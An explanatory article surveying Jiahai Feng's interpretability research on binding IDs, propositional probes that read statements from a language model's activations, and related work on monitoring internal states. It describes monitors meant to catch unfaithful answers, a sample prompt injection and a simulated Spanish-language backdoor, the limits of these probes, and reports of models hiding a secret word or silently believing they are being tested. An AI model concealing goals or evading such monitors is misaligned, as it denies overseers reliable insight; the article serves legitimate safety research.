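# Jiahai Feng on how language models bind entities and generalize from finetuned facts

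## Who is Jiahai Feng, and what does he want interpretability to do?

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Jiahai Feng works on the interpretability of language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. He did his published interpretability work at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly with the computer scientists Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt is an assistant professor who also founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding advanced AI systems, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme.

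The three core papers in this work concern how models handle facts. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that a model keeps apart the people in a text by using binding IDs, abstract tags that link each person to what the text says about them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used that finding in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* to build a tool that reads statements such as "Alice lives in Laos" out of a model's internal state. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) described extractive structures, the groups of parts inside a model that let it answer questions about what follows from a fact it learned in training. ML Anthology's *Feng, Jiahai* lists the binding paper at ICLR in 2024, the probes paper at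 ICLR in 2025 and the extractive structures paper at ICML in 2025, all large machine learning conferences.

According to the papers' acknowledgements, the Long-Term Future Fund supported Feng during his work on the binding paper, and an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship supported him during the other two. The fund makes grants for work on long-term risks, including those from AI.

Feng worked on reasoning and symbols before he studied how language models work internally. The earliest paper listed in dblp's *Jiahai Feng* is *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), which presents a method for finding formulas that fit a set of data. He developed it with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. In a 2022 paper with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, he tested language models on unfamiliar reasoning tasks and tried to make their behaviour more like that of people. His later work also shows an interest in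 human thought. Feng and Steinhardt introduce binding as a fundamental problem of psychology before explaining how a model solves it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and its most recent version, dated September 2026, still gives Feng's affiliation as Berkeley.

### Two places for a fact

The binding paper opens with a two-sentence text: "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in, a model needs to know that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it must have learned in training, and that Bob lives in that capital, which it can learn only from the text because Feng and Steinhardt made Bob up.

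A model begins by cutting a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it computes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers that alter it one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Tulu-2-13b, the model on which Feng and colleagues tested their probes, there are 40 layers and each activation consists of 5,120 numbers. A layer leaves the old vector in place and adds to it. If *x* is the activation that enters a layer, the activation that leaves it is

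*x* + *a* + *m*,

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* the contribution of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads and MLPs are the components of a model. An attention head moves information from one token to another, while an MLP transforms whatever is already present at a single token.

Attention heads in these models move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "France" can carry information about Alice, but not the other way around. When the model reaches the question, everything it can use about Alice and Bob, including the fact about Bob, must be in the activations of the text's tokens.

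The fact about Bangkok is in the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each component does with the vectors it receives. The weights change during training but not when the model reads a text. If someone deletes the two sentences and starts a new conversation, the model can still name the capital of Thailand, but it no longer has the information about Bob, which was only in the activations.

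Finetuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, can put a new fact into a model's weights. In the extractive structures paper, Feng and colleagues use the example "John Doe lives in Tokyo." After finetuning on that sentence, a model can answer "Tokyo" when asked where John Doe lives, even if the prompt doesn't mention the city. Feng studies these changes to the weights in his work on extractive structures, and studies activations in his work on binding IDs and propositional probes.

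### Reading an activation and replacing one

Researchers often use a probe to find out what an activation's 5,120 numbers represent. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation. Feng and colleagues' country probe has one direction in activation space for each country on a list. It scores each country by taking the dot product of the activation with that country's direction, which measures how closely the two line up, and returns the country with the highest score. If every score falls below a threshold, the probe classifies the token as not standing for any country.

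A successful probe shows that an activation contains the information, but the model may not use it, since activations can contain information that has no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use causal interventions, in which they replace or alter part of the model's activations or weights and observe how its answers change. Feng and Steinhardt rely on this method throughout, and their basic version copies an activation from one text into another. In the following example, the first text is about Alice and Bob, and the second places Carol in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Peru.

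1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob, and store the activations of every token at every layer.
2. Run the model on the text about Carol and Dave, and store its activations too.
3. In the first set, remove the activations at "France" and put the activations at "Italy" in their place, at every layer. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives and where Bob lives, and let it answer from the altered set.

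In step 3, Feng and Steinhardt freeze the later activations at their original values. Otherwise, the tokens after "France" would take in information from it, and a change there would spread to "Bob" and "Thailand". They want to know how the finished record of a text affects the answers, and leave aside how the model built it.

If the model still placed Alice in Paris, the activations at "France" would have no role in the answer. If it switched completely to the second text and could say where Carol lives, the activations at a single word would have to contain that entire text. Feng and Steinhardt considered both outcomes implausible, and their results on LLaMA 30-b, an openly available model from Meta, fall in between. The model places Alice in Rome and keeps Bob in Bangkok. It treats the transplanted country as Alice's even though no sentence put her in Italy, which Feng and Steinhardt explain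 with binding IDs.

As shorthand, the authors say that the model "believes" a text when its answers agree with it. They add in a footnote that they do not claim models have beliefs as people do.

Interventions on weights follow the same logic. To test whether an MLP stores a finetuned fact, Feng and colleagues replace its original weights with its finetuned ones, leave the rest of the original model unchanged, and measure whether the correct answer becomes more probable.

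### What the research is for

Feng's published aims come from papers he wrote with others, so they are his co-authors' as much as his own. Some have much more evidence behind them than others.

Feng and Steinhardt end the binding paper with a research programme for explaining how models reason, which is to break reasoning down into primitive skills and find the mechanism behind each. Binding is a good place to start because almost any question about a text with two people in it requires it. If a modest number of skills recur across many tasks, researchers would not have to explain every task from scratch. Feng and Steinhardt found a mechanism for binding that appears in several tasks. They leave the other skills to future work, and hope those mechanisms will be as easy to interpret.

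In the same paper, Feng and Steinhardt found that binding was easier to understand in larger models, though many people expect larger models to be more complicated and so harder to understand. In the two families of models they examined, LLaMA and Pythia, only the larger models showed binding IDs, and interventions on the IDs worked more reliably as the models grew. This result concerns only one skill.

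Because two unrelated model families arrived at the same solution, Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models in general may converge on shared ways of representing the world, driven by the nature of human language and the models' shared learning tendencies. This would be very useful, because researchers could study one large model and apply what they learned to others. It would have helped Feng and Steinhardt themselves, who left the largest LLaMA model out of their comparison for computational reasons. But two families sharing one mechanism is weak evidence for a claim about large models in general.

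The probes paper shifts the emphasis from explanation to safety. A language model sometimes gives an answer that conflicts with the text it was given. Someone may have put a misleading instruction in the text or tampered with the model's training, or the model may have picked up a bias. Feng and colleagues call an output faithful when it agrees with the text. They hypothesize that a model builds an internal record of what it reads, which an observer can write down as simple statements, and that this record can stay faithful even when the answer does not. If both hypotheses hold, a monitor could read the record while the model is running and raise an alarm when the record and the answer conflict.

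The authors report evidence for both hypotheses from what they call a "small, closed world". Every text in their main experiments describes two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They hope the probes can lead to working monitors, provided someone can scale them to "sufficient complexity to be useful". They think this depends on further discoveries about how models represent meaning, such as who plays which role in an event and how a situation changes over time. They see the greatest need for monitors in detecting unintended tendencies, which developers often notice only after releasing a model.

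The more recent paper on layers gives a reason to be careful with any method that reads a single layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven families of open models, the vector a layer adds to an activation points partly against the vector the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several possible features for a token and the next removes those that do not fit the context. If so, some of what a researcher finds at any given layer may be removed by the next.

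Feng's most far-reaching aim is a theory of generalization, which would explain how a model comes to handle cases that were not in its training data. Feng and colleagues argue that a standard view in statistics, in which training picks a model that fits the data from all those a given design allows, leaves out time. They describe training as a "dynamical process", in which what a model learns from a sentence depends on what it has already learned. In an experiment that supports this, models trained on the same facts and the same consequences in different orders learned all of them, but then differed in how well they could work out the consequences of new facts. They "hope" extractive structures can lead to a general theory that takes such effects into account.

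In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an undated earlier draft on Feng's website, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made bolder claims about what such a theory might do. Developers are often surprised by what a trained model can do, and the draft proposed that a theory could "perhaps predict the existence or the impossibility of certain capabilities". Predicting impossibility would matter most for safety, since tests can reveal that a model has an ability but can seldom rule one out. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suggested that a complete classification of the possible extractive structures could put strong bounds on the forms of generalization that can occur, though they called this "ambitious". In the published paper, they suggest more modestly that the principles behind this kind of generalization could offer insights for designing robust and safe systems.

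## How does a language model keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

When Feng and Steinhardt put the activations at "Italy" in place of those at "France", LLaMA 30-b treated Italy as Alice's country. Each of the two countries belonged to the first person in its text, and Feng and Steinhardt propose that this gave them the same binding ID, or tag. They describe the mechanism in four steps:

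1. For each pair, numbered *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the model creates a tag that does not depend on who or what is in the pair.
2. At the entity's token, it stores the entity together with tag *k*.
3. At the attribute's token, it stores the attribute together with tag *k*.
4. When a question names an entity, the model finds the attribute with the matching tag and answers with it.

Italy carried tag 0 from its own text, so in the new text it matched Alice. The same swap works for people. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced Alice with Carol and France with Italy, the model correctly answered where Carol lives, and when they asked about Alice, it gave every city roughly the same probability. They also make the stronger claim that only the content and the tag in these activations affect the answer.

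A model could also match people with countries by the positions of their names in the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which all the models they studied use to represent word order. At every layer, RoPE takes the vectors that attention heads compare and rotates them through an angle that depends on each token's position. The model does not store this rotation in the activation, so a researcher can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content.

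Feng and Steinhardt shifted the activations of the two people token by token until they had swapped positions. If the model used token position to match people with countries, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Shifting the countries' activations had a small effect. The later a country appeared to be in the text, the more probable it became as an answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to who lives where, and correct for it by subtracting each country's typical score before comparing countries.

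### Changing a tag by adding a vector

Swapping an activation replaces its content along with its tag. To change only the tag, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model simply adds the two together:

activation of entity *e* in pair *k* = *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)

activation of attribute *a* in pair *k* = *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*)

Here *f* is a content vector and *b* is a binding vector. Entities and attributes have their own binding vectors, so a tag consists of two vectors that need not be equal. Researchers can't observe a binding vector directly, because every activation also includes content, but they can estimate the difference between two of them. If the same country appears first in one text and second in another, its content vector cancels out:

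[*f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1)] − [*f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0)] = *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0)

Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference over 500 samples with random countries to cancel out the content. They then added this average to the activation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. If the account is right, this swaps the countries' tags, and the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA 30-b still answered in line with the original text.

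| Binding vectors switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently chose the other person's city. If the intervention had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. Switching both sides makes the tags match again, which restores the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

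The model can also reason from the changed tags. In a harder test, the text gave each person's country, and the question gave the favourite colour of the person living in each of several cities. To work out which colour Elizabeth liked, the model had to match her country to one of the cities. LLaMA 65-b was right in 73% of cases for one person and 79% for the other. Switching one side's vectors cut accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and switching both sides brought it back up to 71% and 77%.

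Tags also seem to lie in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tag, which left the model guessing, and then added various combinations of the difference vectors. Accuracy recovered when the two new tags were far apart, even for combinations the model had not produced, but stayed near 50% when they were close together. They infer that there is a binding subspace in which distance determines how well the model can tell two tags apart. In later work on probes, Feng and colleagues located this subspace with a method based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

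### Other tasks and an exception

If the tags are abstract, vectors from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts with three people and three countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. They subtracted the tags and added difference vectors they had estimated from other tasks.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
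| Texts that list all the people before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The result for coloured shapes is the most striking, because those texts mention neither people nor places and the colour serves as the entity. Results for biographies were much worse. Each biography is about a sentence long, so its tag might not be located at any single token, and Feng and Steinhardt had not expected the method to work on the attribute side.

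The LLaMA and Pythia models, in which such interventions worked better with size, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that the binding ID account doesn't explain. They gave Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model finetuned to follow instructions, a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then a film review to classify by letter. In a second list, they swapped the letters but kept the options in the same order. If the model used binding IDs, the activations at the end of "Negative" would be the same in both lists, because the word and its position among the options are the same. But copying the activations at the ends of the options from one list to the other almost completely switched the model's answers, so these activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding". They did not establish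 why the model uses it here.

### How the model finds a matching tag

The experiments with binding vectors show what the activations contain, but not which components write the tags or compare them. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the components involved in a similar task. Their texts assign objects to seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q"), and the model has to say what one box contains. In Llama-7B, they identified 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66 when every other head's output was fixed at its average. Chance accuracy is 0.14.

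The heads work in successive groups. The first gathers information about a clause at the box's label. When the question repeats the label, the middle groups retrieve the position of the right object and pass it to the final token, where the last group uses it to find and copy the object. By transplanting the heads' outputs between texts, Prakash and colleagues established that the middle groups mainly pass on the object's position, rather than its name or the box's label. Random words at the start of the text made little difference to these transplants, but extra boxes before the right one made them fail more often. The researchers suspected that the model counts the box-object pairs from the start of the text.

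Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to activations from Llama2-7B and several other models. They found a direction along which the activations for boxes were arranged in the order the text introduced the boxes. In a text where the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, moving the activation at "Z" one step along this direction led the model to say that Box Z contains the stone, and moving it two steps led the model to say the map. With some steps, the model repeated or skipped an object. When they put filler words at the start of the text, the value along this direction still tracked the order of the boxes but showed almost no correlation with token position.

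Feng and Steinhardt's "position independence" refers to token positions, such as whether "France" is the eighth or the twentieth token. Later authors use "positional mechanism" to mean that a model selects a pair by its order among the pairs, such as the third one. The two findings are compatible because if an activation contains the information "third pair", it keeps that information when a researcher changes its apparent token position. Feng and Steinhardt themselves number the tags by the order of the pairs.

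Feng and Steinhardt leave open what a tag means. In their tasks the *k*-th entity always goes with the *k*-th attribute, so a tag meaning "these belong together" would predict the same answers as one meaning "these came third". Dai and colleagues separated the two meanings using texts that mention objects and boxes in turn without putting anything in a box. The order of the objects still matched that of the boxes along the same direction, only slightly less closely. This suggests that the direction mainly records order, which the model then uses for binding. However, Dai and colleagues took their activations from the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed those in the text.

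*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models also match order tags. It tested them on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model places one copy of an order tag beside the drink, as an address, and another at the final token, as a pointer. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink. In Llama-3-70B, transplanting the final token's activation from another story at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model name the drink at the corresponding place in the original story. After layer 56, the same transplant made it name the other story's drink. The model evidently looks up the answer between layers 52 and 56, using an attention head to compare tags, much as Feng and Steinhardt had guessed.

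Most texts give more than one attribute for each entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies such texts, for example ones that state both where a table was made and where it was designed. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the attributes' activations form a grid, with the order of the entities along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. Moving an attribute across the grid changed the model's answers. The grid largely kept its shape when the researchers shuffled the attributes of later entities, so it reflects more than word order.

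The grid shifts from one topic to another, so a projection fitted to texts about one topic often worked poorly on texts about another until a vector was added to correct for the shift. This qualifies Feng and Steinhardt's suggestion that all tasks share a single subspace. Their transfer tests used differences between tags, so any shift common to all the tags would cancel out.

### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contain two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, used lists of 20 groups and designed a test that separates three ways of finding an answer. A short version of it has two texts:

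- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They took the activation at the last token of the question about Ann, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the question about Tim. The new answer reveals what the activation contained:

| Answer | What the activation pointed to | Name of the mechanism |
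|---|---|---|
| jam | the second pair | positional |
| ale | whatever goes with Ann | lexical |
| pie | the word "pie" itself | reflexive |

A model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention heads can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a matching mark there. An earlier step has to produce a pointer to Tim.

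In Gemma-2-2b, the positional mechanism dominated at both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the positional mechanism is imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more exact and compensated for that imprecision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks.

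They then built a formula to predict the model's answers. It gives each group in the list a score with three parts. The first comes from a bell curve centred on the group that the positional mechanism points to, and this curve is wider in the middle of the list. The other two are fixed bonuses, one for the group that each of the other two mechanisms points to. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95. Predictions from exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Part of that poor score comes from assuming that position is exact, since the bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The model therefore still uses order in long lists, but imprecisely.

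Token position matters too once a text is long enough. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Feng and Steinhardt used short texts, so they couldn't have seen this.

The lexical mechanism does conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's claim that only content and tag affect the answer. It works only if the activation at "ale" also contains information about Ann, which is close to the direct binding that they treated as an exception. Their swaps succeeded because the order tag is enough in a list of two. In longer lists, models combine the tag with direct information about the partner.

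How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism explained the most answers in all 13 models that apply RoPE the same way at every layer. In the nine models that handle position differently across layers, as many recent designs do, the lexical or reflexive mechanism explained the most. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms could explain, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

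These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. Limiting half the layers to nearby text did not weaken the positional mechanism. When the layers that see the whole text also lacked RoPE, the ratio of positional to other answers fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

Training data may matter more for whether binding IDs develop at all. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that varied data led to a binding-ID mechanism. A sign of it appeared even in networks made only of MLPs, with no attention heads. Together, these results give some support to the conjecture that different models converge on the same solution, but models clearly vary in how much they rely on it.

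### When the facts change partway through a text

In all these experiments, what the text says about an entity stays true to the end. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Probes for which box held an object stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The model apparently gathers the information it needs once the question names a box, rather than keeping an up-to-date list of every box's contents.

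When a text puts a new object into a box, the model reuses the subspace that carries the order information for the original contents. For removal, Tang and colleagues instead found a "remove" mark at the object's token that makes the model less likely to name the object, whichever box the question is about. Erasing this mark made the model name the object again, while the same operation at the box's token had no effect. The standard test didn't reveal the model's failure to tie removal to a particular box, because each object appears in only one box and ignoring the box never causes a mistake.

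From this, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of error and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the hat from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3, and asks about Box 3 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Removes the pill from one box and asks about another that also has a pill | 0.56 | 0.27 |
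| Removes the peach from one box, puts it into another and asks about that one | 0.62 | 0.01 |

When the models failed, erasing the mark at the best single layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of cases for the hat and the pill. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of cases in CodeLlama-13B and 50% in Llama-3.1-70B, probably because the model also has to determine which operation came last. The larger model made fewer errors of every kind, and almost none with the peach, so the problem may have largely disappeared in stronger models, which Tang and colleagues did not test.

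## Can a model's internal record of a text be read out and checked against its answers?

Erasing the "remove" mark identified by Tang and colleagues often restored the right answer, so in those cases the model's activations still contained that answer when its output was wrong. Feng and colleagues designed propositional probes, which read statements out of a model's activations, to catch such mismatches.

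Feng and colleagues build statements from parts, because training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical. The texts in their main experiments draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 different statements. Their method needs only 131 directions, one for each name or attribute, and a score for whether two activations belong together.

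### From words to statements

For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the method works as follows:

1. A name probe goes through the activations at layer 20, token by token. It finds Alice and Bob at their names and returns nothing elsewhere.
2. A country probe does the same and finds Laos and Peru.
3. A similarity score compares the activation at "Laos" with those at "Alice" and "Bob". It should be higher for "Alice", because the two share a binding ID, and the method then outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos).
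4. The same comparison for "Peru" gives LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The method ignores the verb. A country always produces LivesIn, a food LikesToEat and an occupation WorksAs.

To find the direction for Peru, for example, Feng and colleagues averaged the activations that represent the country across many texts and subtracted the mean for all countries. To decide which token and layer to use, they estimated from gradients how much each activation contributed to the model's answers. Most of the information was at the last token of the word, in the middle layers.

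### Finding the binding subspace

The similarity score has to depend only on the binding vectors of "Alice" and "Laos", not on what the words mean. The differences that Feng and Steinhardt estimated don't show how a person's binding vector relates to a country's. Feng and colleagues assume that a matrix *H* connects them, so that *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)<sup>T</sup>*H* *b*<sub>A</sub>(*j*) is large only when *k* = *j*. They estimate *H* in three steps, using texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."

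1. Erase the binding. They move both people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and the right country gets a probability of about 0.5.
2. Nudge the activations. They add a vector *x* to John's activation and subtract it from Mary's, then add a vector *y* to Spain's and subtract it from Singapore's.
3. Ask where each person lives. The average probability of the right country is *F*(*x*, *y*).

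Nudging only the people should achieve nothing, because the countries still share one tag. The right answer should become more probable only if *x* and *y* match. The simplest function that behaves this way is

*F*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.5 + *x*<sup>T</sup>*Hy*,

and differentiating it once by *x* and once by *y* leaves *H*. This second derivative, a block of the Hessian, covers all pairs of small nudges at once, so nobody has to try them one by one.

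A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in *H* by how strongly they affect binding. Feng and colleagues keep the top 50 of 5,120. To score two activations, they project both onto these directions and take a dot product in which stronger directions count for more. They do this at layer 15, where they suspect a person and the matching attribute share a binding vector.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they took texts with three people and swapped only this 50-dimensional part of the activations between two of them. The two people's attributes switched as predicted. Swaps involving the third person also worked, although the Hessian was computed from texts with only two people. An alternative method, which learns a subspace by gradient descent on successful swaps, failed to swap the second and third people, and random subspaces of any size failed too.

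### Stories and translations

Each text in the tests on Tulu-2-13b contains six statements, three about each of two people. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts from a fixed template, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite such texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They also used separate samples of the stories and translations to set the probes' thresholds.

Exact match is the share of texts for which the method returns exactly the six correct statements. The Jaccard index gives partial credit. For each text, it divides the number of correct statements returned by the number of distinct statements that are returned, correct or both, and it then averages the result over all texts. If the method returns five correct statements and one wrong one, the text scores 5/7, or 0.71, on the Jaccard index but counts as a failure for exact match.

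For comparison, the authors asked the model itself for the names and then for each person's attributes, restricting its answers to the same lists.

| Text | Exact match, probes | Exact match, prompting | Jaccard, probes | Jaccard, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The Jaccard scores show that the probes recover most of the content of texts quite unlike their training data. But exact match matters a great deal for a monitor, because one that flagged every disagreement between the probes and the model's answers would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Prompting recovers everything from 93% of the stories and the probes from only 55%, so in at least 38% of ordinary stories the two would disagree even though the model had answered correctly.

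Much of the drop in exact match comes from errors in recognizing words rather than in pairing them. The food probe found exactly the right foods in every template text, but in only 85% of the stories and 58% of the Spanish texts. If the four probes' errors were independent, they alone would limit exact match to about 0.68 on stories and 0.35 on Spanish texts. Better word probes might therefore raise exact match considerably.

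The pairing step depends heavily on the Hessian. Replacing the Hessian's subspace with one from the rival method lowered the Jaccard index on templates from 0.99 to 0.35. Assigning every attribute to the same person would score about as well, because three statements would be right, three wrong and three missing.

### When the model answers wrongly

Feng and colleagues then made the model's answers unfaithful in two ways. They put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the text, a simple prompt injection (an instruction slipped into a model's input). Separately, they finetuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. This imitates a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under certain conditions. English-speaking users would be unlikely to notice this one. The table gives the Jaccard index.

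| Setting | Probes | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction, templates | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Inserted instruction, stories | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Inserted instruction, Spanish | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Finetuned to answer wrongly, Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The instruction barely affected the probes' accuracy. Finetuning reduced it more, with exact match in Spanish falling from 0.26 to 0.09. The experiment can't show whether finetuning corrupted the model's record of the text or moved the record away from the directions that the probes read.

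The third setting uses a bias the model already had. A text might place a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then state that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. When asked for the CEO's gender, the model is wrong more often if the text goes against the stereotype. Feng and colleagues compared its answers with a simpler probe, which checks whether the activation at "CEO" is more similar to the one at "male" or the one at "female". The probe was much less biased than the answers, but it also did worse on texts that went against the stereotype. They conclude that bias enters both when the model builds its record of the text and when it answers from that record.

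### Is the record faithful?

From these results, Feng and colleagues infer that language models "often encode a faithful world model but decode it unfaithfully". The results for the inserted instruction fit this well, but three settings are too few to support "often", and two of them are set up in a way that favours the hypothesis. The inserted instruction told the model to answer the opposite, and the finetuning rewarded wrong replies to questions that came after the text, so neither should make the model misread the text. Gender bias can also affect the reading, and in that setting the internal record was less faithful.

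The record's role when the model answers wrongly is also unclear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Feng and colleagues used swaps to show that the model uses the binding subspace when it answers normally. They did not repeat the swaps under the inserted instruction or after the finetuning, so they have not shown that the model uses the correct record in those cases and then gives a different answer.

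The method has other problems that don't appear in the closed world. Because it ignores verbs, it would turn "Alice has never lived in Laos" into LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It also assigns every attribute it finds to the best-matching person, even if the match is poor. The grid that Dai and colleagues found could help with texts that give two countries for one object. They were able to predict the order numbers of both the object and the relation using two to five dimensions of the attribute's activation. A monitor would still need a way to identify the second relation as, for example, "designed in".

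Longer texts are also a problem. With three people, the similarity score does not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their binding information works. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 50 dimensions they use include some unrelated to binding or omit some that are involved in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in exploratory tests on a different task, where simple probes read a model's choice almost perfectly but the links between the model's representations and arbitrary labels were hard to recover.

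Word order also affects the probes. Extra phrases between a name and its country did not lower accuracy, but exact match fell to 44% when the text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave Bob's country first. Pairing by order alone would score 0% on such texts and random pairing 25%, so the subspace seems to encode both order and meaning. Most failures occurred because the method assigned both countries to one person, and forbidding this raised exact match to 76%.

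The hypothesis also assumes that a finished record exists. Tang and colleagues found little sign that models keep an up-to-date list of the boxes' contents before the question names a box. If models handle other changing situations the same way, a probe that reads only the text's activations will miss facts that the model computes later.

Even a perfect propositional probe would recover only what the text says, and anyone who has the text could more simply ask a second, trusted model to extract the same statements. Feng and colleagues compared their probes only with prompting the model under study. Reading activations has a clearer advantage when the information is not in the text, for example when a model conceals a goal or suspects that it is being tested.

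### Reading internal states in 2026

Most later work has moved towards studying this kind of hidden information and building tools that describe activations in ordinary language. In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Activation Oracles*, using about a million varied training examples. They insert activations from the model under study into the prompt of a copy trained to answer questions about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

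In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another test used 100 invented people whose favourite foods, countries and other attributes a model had learned through finetuning. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. These facts are in the weights, not the text, so they are much harder to read out than the facts in Feng's experiments. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles are often wrong and do not indicate when an answer is uncertain.

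*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. The method trains two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both models to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. During checks before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

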